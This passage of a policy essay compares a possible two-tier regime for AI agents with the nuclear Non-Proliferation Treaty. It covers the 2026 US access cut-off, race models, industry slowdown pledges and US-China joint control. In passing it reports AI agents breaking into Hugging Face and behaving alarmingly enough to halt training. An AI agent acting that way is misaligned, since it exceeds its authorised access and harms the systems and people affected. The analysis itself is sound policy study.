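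"Rival" may also be too strong a word. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants said the new treaty complements the older one. No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to join it. The states that joined added a second promise not to build the bomb, which the nuclear powers can easily tolerate.

### Motive or excuse

Advocates of disarmament often claim that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm undermines the treaty. The strong version of the claim is that this failure leads other states to build nuclear weapons, and the weaker version is that it makes them less willing to help with inspections, sanctions and export controls. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, came close to the strong version after the 2026 conference, when she said the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other states would keep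 their commitments if the nuclear powers neglected their own.

History gives little support to the claim that superpower disarmament strongly discourages other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The superpowers' arsenals were growing in the early 1970s, yet membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975. From the mid-1980s the arsenals shrank by more than half, and in those years India, Pakistan and North Korea became openly nuclear-armed. Many other things changed at the same time, so disarmament may still have some effect, but a strong effect ought to be easier to see.

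The rival explanation is that states decide whether to seek a bomb based on their security. On this view, a state needs a bomb less if it has American protection and more if it faces a hostile nuclear power, whether or not the nuclear powers honor their Article VI commitment to pursue disarmament. Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals could even backfire if they led Japan or South Korea to doubt the protection they rely on. A government that wants a bomb for security reasons will still complain about unequal treatment, because that is easier to defend in public than its own ambition.

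The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the dispute in a 2012 article in *International Security* and found that both camps had mostly asserted their conclusions. He distinguished several ways disarmament might affect other states' behaviour, such as strengthening a shared norm, repaying a concession, or helping officials who favour cooperation win arguments at home. He judged that a link probably exists but is modest and varies between states.

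A grievance could be widespread and still change little. Suppose that 100 states are deciding whether to accept stricter inspections, and that the net benefit to each, leaving resentment aside, is spread evenly between −10 and 10. About 50 would accept. If every state resented the holders enough to subtract 1 from its benefit, only those whose benefit was between 0 and 1, about five states, would change their minds. The figures are invented, but they suggest looking for the effect among waverers such as Brazil, rather than in states that are desperate for a bomb or have no interest in one.

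Events in 2010 are consistent with disarmament having a modest effect on other states' cooperation. President Obama had committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and he signed New START with Russia that April. In May the review conference agreed on a final document. In June the Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran, but Brazil and Turkey voted against. A better record on disarmament may have helped diplomatically, but it did not win over every state whose help Washington wanted.

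Asterisk's history of nonproliferation makes the two explanations less opposed than they look. It credits security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions or force, but suggests that a global norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more. Allies who resent unequal treatment still need Washington, so their resentment does little damage to the alliance. But the norm depends on governments continuing to think it fair, or at least normal, and unequal treatment could slowly weaken it in ways that a count of nuclear-armed states would not show.

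### What excluded states said about AI in 2026

No country has signed a treaty giving up the right to build AI agents, so none can yet withdraw from one or violate it. But the June directive, which cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models for 18 days, prompted versions of all four complaints.

European officials objected that Washington had put Europe in the wrong class of countries. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Neither objected to keeping powerful models from countries that Washington has reason to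 distrust.

Indians had more reason to feel that someone had broken a promise. Das and Aryan (2026) report in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that the order came weeks after Anthropic included India in Project Glasswing. It also came about a week after Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services company, announced a partnership that included 50,000 licences for its staff. The US government had not offered this access itself, but it could still cancel a private company's offer.

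Neehar Pathare, who runs the Indian cybersecurity company 63SATS, told Das and Aryan that without Mythos-class models, repairs that took hours would again take weeks. In Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*, he warned of an "asymmetry of defence", since others would still have the better tools. His estimate of the delay is hard to check, especially because Indian organizations had only just got access to Mythos. Several Indian and German experts also made the wider point that a foreign government could switch off a model overnight.

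### What they did

India's first response was diplomatic. A senior official told Das and Aryan that the government would raise the loss of access with Washington. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government also started work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

India had begun spending earlier, through its IndiaAI Mission, which dates from March 2024 and has a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.1 billion. By the month of the directive, India had secured more than 45,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. In November 2026 the government unveiled three domestic models, the largest with 26 billion parameters. But Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) notes that India still relies heavily on foreign models and imported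 chips. The developer of the two smaller models trained them on Google's hardware.

Opinion in India was divided over how to respond. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, took the order as proof that India must find its own way. Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* reports that others, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, had argued that India would gain more by building applications than by competing to train the largest models. European researchers were similarly divided. The Decoder quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wants a joint European effort on the scale of Airbus, and Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who doubts that Europe could match Mythos. Röttger would instead secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats.

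The European Union has mostly chosen to build its own AI capacity. At the end of July it invited bids for seven large AI computing centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026), though it had announced a similar plan in early 2025. European countries have also agreed to set up a joint research laboratory with over €1 billion of initial funding. It is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. In December eight companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, pledged to work together on AI projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, justifying such investment by citing restrictions imposed by China as well as the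 United States. Virkkunen has spoken of a fund of about €50 billion for technology companies, but the proposal has no fixed budget, according to CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum*.

The United Arab Emirates had decided how to deal with its dependence before the directive, so its main investments are not a reaction to it. It tied itself more closely to the United States while keeping a modest alternative of its own. In 2025 it agreed with Washington to host a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the US government approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42. An Emirati state institute also publishes the open-weight Falcon models.

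| Response | Statement or action | Under way before June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| European objections to discrimination | Statement | No |
| India's plan to raise access with Washington | Statement of intent | It had sought wider access from Anthropic |
| Indian chips and domestic models | Action | Yes, since 2024 |
| Seven European computing centres | Call for bids; nothing built under it yet | Announced in 2025 |
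| Joint European laboratory | Agreement with initial funding | Not due to open until 2027 |
| European technology fund | Proposal | No fixed budget yet |
| Emirati campus and chip imports | Action | Yes, since 2025 |

Most of the real spending therefore began before the June directive. The directive gave governments a better argument for programmes they already wanted, much as Article VI has given some states a respectable reason to refuse inspections. It may still have made those programmes larger or harder to cancel. This matters for a two-tier regime because a national laboratory or data centre that is a lawful hedge today would, under a ban on agents, be the equipment a country needed to cheat or leave.

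### The gap between the best model and the free one

How much a country loses when a holder cuts it off depends on what else it can use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". It combines the size of this premium with the speed of AI progress to define four scenarios for countries other than the United States and China. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage" cover the other three combinations.

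Chokepoint World is the closest to a two-tier regime. One company or a small group has systems that others cannot copy, American export controls preserve the lead in chips, and security agencies push to limit access as the models become more dangerous. The world divides into AI haves and have-nots. The Carnegie paper describes the events of June 2026 as the beginnings of such a world.

The size of the gap in quality between restricted and free models affects some complaints much more than others. When the gap is small, a country that loses access loses few benefits and is not much more exposed, but it may be just as angry about its status or a broken promise. Angry speeches are therefore a poor guide to how a country will behave. A government that expects a large gap has reason to invest even if it has no complaint about fairness.

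For many countries, a national model is also a doubtful investment. Experts in the Financial Express report on the June curbs estimated that closing India's gap in computing would take tens of billions of dollars, many times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. The Carnegie paper favours finding a position in the supply chain that the United States cannot easily do without. The Netherlands has one in ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Non-nuclear states had comparable leverage through their votes in 1995, but they could use it only once, whereas a supplier can keep its leverage until someone replaces it.

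Countries with no such leverage may find China's offer more attractive. On 17 June, while G7 leaders were discussing access to American models for "trusted partners", China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up work on creating a global AI cooperation organization and invited every country to join. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, sees two systems forming. China's proposal is a rival institution, but it comes from a leading power, whereas the treaty of 2017 came from excluded states. The organization is still mainly a promise, while the free models that Chinese companies publish are already in use. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, which answers the complaint about exposure better than any American assurance could, though the companies can still choose not to release their next models.

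## Does limiting agents to a few holders slow the race?

The laboratories and data centres that India and the European Union are building would matter more if a treaty reserved AI agents for a few holders. Such a treaty could leave three races running. In the entry race, parties hurry to qualify as holders before the group closes. In the holders' race, holders compete to build the strongest agent. In the secret race, excluded parties build banned agents. A rule that ends one of these races may speed up another.

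The entry race depends mainly on when people learn the cut-off date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could read the final text and then qualify by testing a bomb. Negotiations for the test-ban treaty, by contrast, pushed some states that already had the bomb to test while they still could. As the talks neared their end, France carried out six nuclear tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China kept testing until July 1996, about two months before the treaty opened for signature. A capability threshold for AI agents, announced in advance, would give developers a similar reason to hurry. A backdated threshold would avoid this, but only if governments knew what each developer had in its laboratory on the chosen date.

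### Why fewer competitors might be more careful

The argument for a small group is that a developer with few rivals is less likely to lose the race by taking its time. Suppose thorough safety testing takes three months, and each rival independently has a 20 percent chance of finishing in that time. A developer that runs the tests has a 20 percent chance of losing the race if it has one rival and about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) if it has four, which makes skipping the tests much more tempting.

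Limiting agents to a few holders slows the race only if the rule removes competitors who had a real chance of winning. Barring a hundred states that could not have built a powerful agent makes no difference to the leaders. The excluded parties must also stop work rather than continue in secret, and the remaining competitors must not become more hostile or more eager to win. That last condition is doubtful, because an exclusive right to hold agents makes winning more valuable.

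### A race in which the least careful team may win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

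The number *µ* represents how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skipping them, but if *µ* is large, the gap in ability is usually too wide for that.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

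In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also loses *ε*/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if it wins. The teams stop cutting their safety when the gain equals the loss:

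*s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

This applies when *µ* is less than *en*. Otherwise, every team takes full precautions. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula depends on their product. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50 percent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1, so replacing five fairly friendly developers with two bitter rivals would not lower the risk. The formula doesn't cover a single team, which has no rivals and would choose complete safety.

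### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins and needs to consider only its lead over the second-strongest team, Δ, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to 1.

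| What each team knows | Risk of disaster | When the formula applies | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | *µ* < *en* | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | *µ* ≤ *e* | 67% | 83% |

The percentages are for *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1. The teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Whether knowing only their own capability is more dangerous than knowing everyone's depends on the other parameters. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when each knows both.

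More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. For large *µ*, the risk in that case is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ). With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, it falls from about 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The result about the number of teams gives less support to a two-tier regime than it seems to. The model compares a world with two teams to a world with five, but a real regime would start with five and exclude the weakest. When capabilities are public, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two teams. With *µ* = 1, that gap averages one-third for two teams and one-sixth for five. Excluding the bottom three of five leaves the gap at one-sixth and the risk at 83 percent. To reduce the risk,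 the regime would have to exclude the runner-up, which is also the team best able to refuse.

The model also doesn't represent time, so it supports a claim about how careful the winner will be but not about how soon anyone will win.

### Races that go on for many rounds

Several later models let developers change course during the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and a team that takes risks may suffer a setback that affects only itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 each round at some expense to the company, while unsafe development moves it forward by 1.5. Within any one round, the unsafe choice gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, although its risk builds up and takes effect at the end. This is true even with only one rival, so limiting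 the race to two companies doesn't remove the temptation to choose unsafe development.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the Armstrong model a commitment by developers to give away much of any enormous profit, which could make winning less important to them. A group of any size could make this commitment.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*.

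The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in a single number. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two evenly matched firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, endless racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm can do better by slowing down even when its rival always races. Between these values, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint.

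In one example, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down. But a slightly more capable firm gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing immediately, and 0.3396 by slowing until its rival, which keeps racing, catches up. Two firms can therefore be stuck in a race that neither wants. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make restraint easier to sustain.

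Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. If a firm can hide a new AI model before deploying it, the firm can race ahead before its rival responds, and a longer delay gives it a larger lead. When the danger is in the middle range but too low to deter racing by itself, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. In the Armstrong model, teams choose their level of safety once, and knowing that a rival is close tempts the leader to reduce safety. In a continuing race, a firm that knows its rival's progress can also match any increase in speed, which makes speeding up less worthwhile. AI development is a continuing race, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether holders should know about each other's progress.

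*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which can reduce that knowledge. Excluded parties that continue in secret would be even harder to observe, and most of these models leave them out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two equal players but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be in the race.

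Another two-player model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, does include a party that is behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an outcome of the model called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and having fewer chips does not end it. A ban enforced only by withholding chips might therefore slow the secret race, but it would not remove the laggard's motive for racing.

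### The arsenals after 1968

The two largest nuclear powers kept racing after the treaty closed the group to new members. In 1968 the United States had about 29,600 warheads, according to figures it later declassified, and the Soviet Union had about 9,500, according to outside estimates. In 1986, when the world total peaked, the United States had about 23,300 and the Soviet Union had between 40,000 and 45,000. Their combined total had grown from about 39,000 to between 63,000 and 68,000.

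All of that growth was Soviet. The American total fell, but the United States kept competing by fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets and by making the missiles more accurate.

These figures show that closing the group of nuclear powers did not prevent an arms race, though it may have limited the race, since more nuclear powers might have produced still larger arsenals. Britain, France and China were also recognized holders, yet each had only a few hundred warheads in 1986. The race was mainly between two governments that each saw the other as its chief enemy, which fits the Armstrong model, where enmity is important.

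The same two governments later reversed the race by agreeing in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range weapons. Having only two main parties made these talks simpler, but there had also been only two during the build-up. Relations between them had changed since then.

### Amodei's call to slow down

The AI race in 2026 also had few leaders. In September, the commentator Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated it. No rule kept other companies out, but the race is some evidence of how a few leading developers behave.

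On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

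Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step at that point.

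The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express, but not all endorsed the same thing. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too and said the companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a standards body that might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

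Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would restrict use without affecting the holders' race to develop stronger models.

### The training pauses

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had already stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks in August, after its agents behaved in alarming ways. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place.

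Anthropic's delay came later. When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring. But smaller research projects continued and would make up part of the lost time.

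Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's training dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company is the only source for both the original schedule and the new one. But it notes that in its October prospectus, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, but Anthropic had still released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

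### Small numbers or frightening incidents

The timing suggests that incidents and stronger models mattered more than the number of companies. Only a few companies led the field in 2023 too, but Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Business Standard attributes the leaders' change of view partly to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI paused in August after trouble with its own agents, without waiting for an agreement with rivals. Anthropic's case is less clear because it denied that any incident had caused its training delay, although Amodei had cited one in September as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

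Having only a few companies in the race may still have made restraint easier. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company with one or two close rivals can at least see whether they are slowing too. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a handful of companies racing for customers and investors is already likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He also notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown.

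A leader has some time to spare, like the strongest team in the Armstrong model, but it usually gets that lead by racing. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, which he calls a race to the top. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this also leads rivals to race towards superintelligence.

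At least one rival did not visibly slow down. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

Fudenberg and Koh's model plausibly explains this mixture. The incidents may have convinced companies that racing was more dangerous than they had thought, which made restraint possible but not certain. The pauses that followed were short, and each company decided independently when to end its own.

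### When closing the group would slow development

Restricting agents to a few holders is most likely to slow development if the rule also limits what those holders may build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no such limit on the nuclear powers, and their arsenals grew. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If a company produces a new model every 120 days and cannot start on the next until the wait is over, a 14-day wait would make each cycle about 12 percent longer, and a 90-day wait 75 percent longer. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

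The holders also have to be able to check on one another, which is much easier with evaluators working inside five companies than inside two hundred. The evaluators would have to be inside because, as The New Indian Express points out, satellites that can count missiles cannot tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions.

A closed group can also slow development by removing competition, whether or not its members become more careful. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that regulation would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. Such a cartel might delay new models and keep the profits without spending the extra time on safety. The rule would therefore have to make permission to continue depend on completed safety work, not just on elapsed time.

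The holders can delay for only so long before the excluded parties catch up. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If American companies waited 90 days after each of two models and Chinese developers did not wait at all, the delay would use up a six-month lead. The American companies would then have to stop waiting, accept losing the lead, or persuade China to wait too.

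## Joint control by the United States and China

If China were persuaded to wait, the United States and China might only hold back at the same time, each for its own reasons. They could also go as far as forming a condominium, in which two or more great powers jointly control a domain and exclude everyone else from it. In a condominium over AI agents, the two governments would decide together which agents anyone may build, keep the strongest for themselves, and act against any third party that built agents that strong.

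### Condominium, hegemony, concert and parallel restraint

Bull (1977), in *The Great Powers and International Order*, says great powers contribute to order among states by managing their relations with each other, for instance by preserving the balance of power, and by exploiting their superior power over everyone else, either alone or together. E-IR, a website on international relations, notes that Bull also thinks great powers hold their position "by right". Two states that the rest of the world merely feared would not quite fit his description.

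Hegemony is leadership by a single power. In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull places it between dominance and primacy. A dominant power habitually uses force against lesser states and ignores their sovereignty, a hegemon uses force reluctantly, and a state with primacy gets its way without force or threats. Washington's decision in June 2026 about which foreigners could use two American models was closer to this kind of one-sided control than to joint rule, although it involved no force.

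Bull discusses concert and condominium together because in both the great powers pursue common policies. The members of a concert consult one another and act together when they agree, as the European powers did after defeating Napoleon. They don't need to reserve anything for themselves, whereas the members of a condominium govern something jointly and keep others out.

Even a concert is hard to start. Jervis (1985) argues in *From Balance to Concert* that concerts have formed only after a large war against a state that threatened to dominate the rest, when the victors still feared another such war and were used to working together. The United States and China have no recent experience of fighting such a war together.

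Parallel restraint is the least demanding option. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training separately, and neither tried to stop a third company from continuing. The United States and China could do the same, which might slow the race for a while but would not protect anyone from an agent built elsewhere.

### The NPT as superpower collusion

The closest precedent for joint control over a dangerous technology is American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) combine two older explanations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a grand bargain that most states joined willingly and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. They argue that neither works without the other. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and were willing to forgo the bomb if others did too. The superpowers had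 to coerce the states that wanted it anyway, which was feasible only because there were so few of them.

The superpowers also had to act together, partly to share the expense. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new nuclear state harms each superpower by 6 units and that stopping one costs 10. Neither superpower would pay 10 to avoid a loss of 6, but both would gain by paying 5 each. Each superpower also feared being exploited if it acted alone. If the United States pressed its allies to give up their programmes while the Soviet Union let its own allies build bombs, the United States would have angered its allies for nothing.

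Coe and Vaynman trace this common interest to trouble inside the two alliances. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, while openly quarrelling with Moscow. Each superpower had learned that an ally with nuclear weapons is harder to control. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of collusion in the treaty's negotiation and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and they conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

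The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the finding, and the two superpowers and several European governments pressed South Africa not to test. South Africa did not carry out the test. Each superpower also put pressure on countries on its own side. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union got North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 by promising it power reactors.

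The theory has met several objections, many of them in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). There, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that unruly allies were the main cause. He thinks the Soviet Union worried more about West Germany than about China. He also argues that once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, both sides needed to stabilize their rivalry, and limiting the spread of weapons was part of that.

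If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing may start to cooperate on AI after an ally's agents cause trouble for one of them. But in Nuti's view, they first have to accept that neither can win the race.

Rivalry between the United States and China could also override their collusion. Hal Brands, another contributor to the forum, quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The United States needed Pakistan's help because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The United States might likewise overlook an ally's banned agent if the ally was useful enough against China.

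The political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether the theory, which assumes two superpowers, can explain what happened after the Cold War, and whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia was eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation depends on. Even American and Russian officials had little in common by 2018. After a treaty meeting in Geneva that year, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* noted that even the two governments' strong dislike of the new treaty banning nuclear weapons did little to unite them.

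### Why China and France stayed out until 1992

The NPT put China and France in the upper tier, yet both refused to join until 1992. They objected to a system that two other governments had designed, even though the ban on acquiring weapons posed little threat to states that already had them. The Chinese press called the treaty a fraud that Washington and Moscow had devised to protect their nuclear monopoly. France said it would not sign but would behave as if it were a member.

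China's suspicion had some basis. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered using force against China's nuclear program, though never when the other was willing. In 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China from getting the bomb or tolerate American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The United States opposed the idea.

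Joint control of AI with the United States would put China in the position it once denounced. Britain, France, India and other countries with capable developers would be excluded, and formal privileges might not be enough to win their support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered China and France such privileges, but both stayed out of it for more than twenty years.

### What the two powers would need

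Joint control would be stable only if both the United States and China wanted to keep strong agents from everyone else. They have some shared interest in doing so, since both would lose if a criminal group ran an agent that attacked hospitals. But Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest free models, which earn China goodwill abroad.

Both governments would also need to control their allies. American export rules cover much of the chip supply, but Washington cannot order France to close the model developer Mistral. China has fewer formal allies, but a company in a friendly country could still train a banned agent from a Chinese model. Each government would suspect the other of using such a company to evade the ban.

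The remaining conditions are that each power can see the other cheating and has time to respond. A repeated game shows why these conditions matter so much.

### A repeated game with an escape

This game and its payoffs are invented for illustration. Two governments agree not to build agents above a certain strength. While both comply, each receives *R* = 3 in every period. A government that cheats gets *T* = 5 in that period. The other normally finds out and stops cooperating, and both then get *P* = 1 in every later period. With probability *q*, however, the cheater gains a lead that prevents the other from ever punishing it, and it continues to get 5 in every period. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's.

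Complying forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth *T* + *d*[*qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*]/(1 − *d*). Compliance is at least as good when

*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other side can punish every cheat, *q* is 0, and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. The discount factor has to be at least 0.625 at *q* = 0.2 and about 0.83 at *q* = 0.4. Once *q* exceeds 0.5, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. Patience usually helps cooperation because a patient government cares more about future punishment, but here it also cares more about a permanent lead.

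AI that accelerates its own development could raise *q* considerably. Suppose a government secretly lets its agents do AI research, and they make two years of ordinary progress in three months. If the rival takes four months to notice, it may be too late to catch up. A state that found ten hidden nuclear warheads on the other side could still retaliate with the thousands it had. A government that discovers its rival has a much stronger AI system may have no comparable way to respond.

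Each period of a permanent lead in AI might also be worth more than an ordinary period of cheating. With *d* at 0.9, the deal above holds if *q* is at most about 0.44. If a permanent lead is worth 10 per period instead of 5, that limit falls to about 0.20.

Fear of the race has the opposite effect. If an open race would bring each side −5 per period instead of 1, because it might end in disaster, the limit rises to about 0.78. The prize would also shrink if the winner could not control what it had built. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If both governments believed him, they would be much less tempted to seek a secret lead.

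The game leaves out the fear of being cheated. A government that thinks its rival may already have cheated has a reason to race first, or to attack while it still can.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

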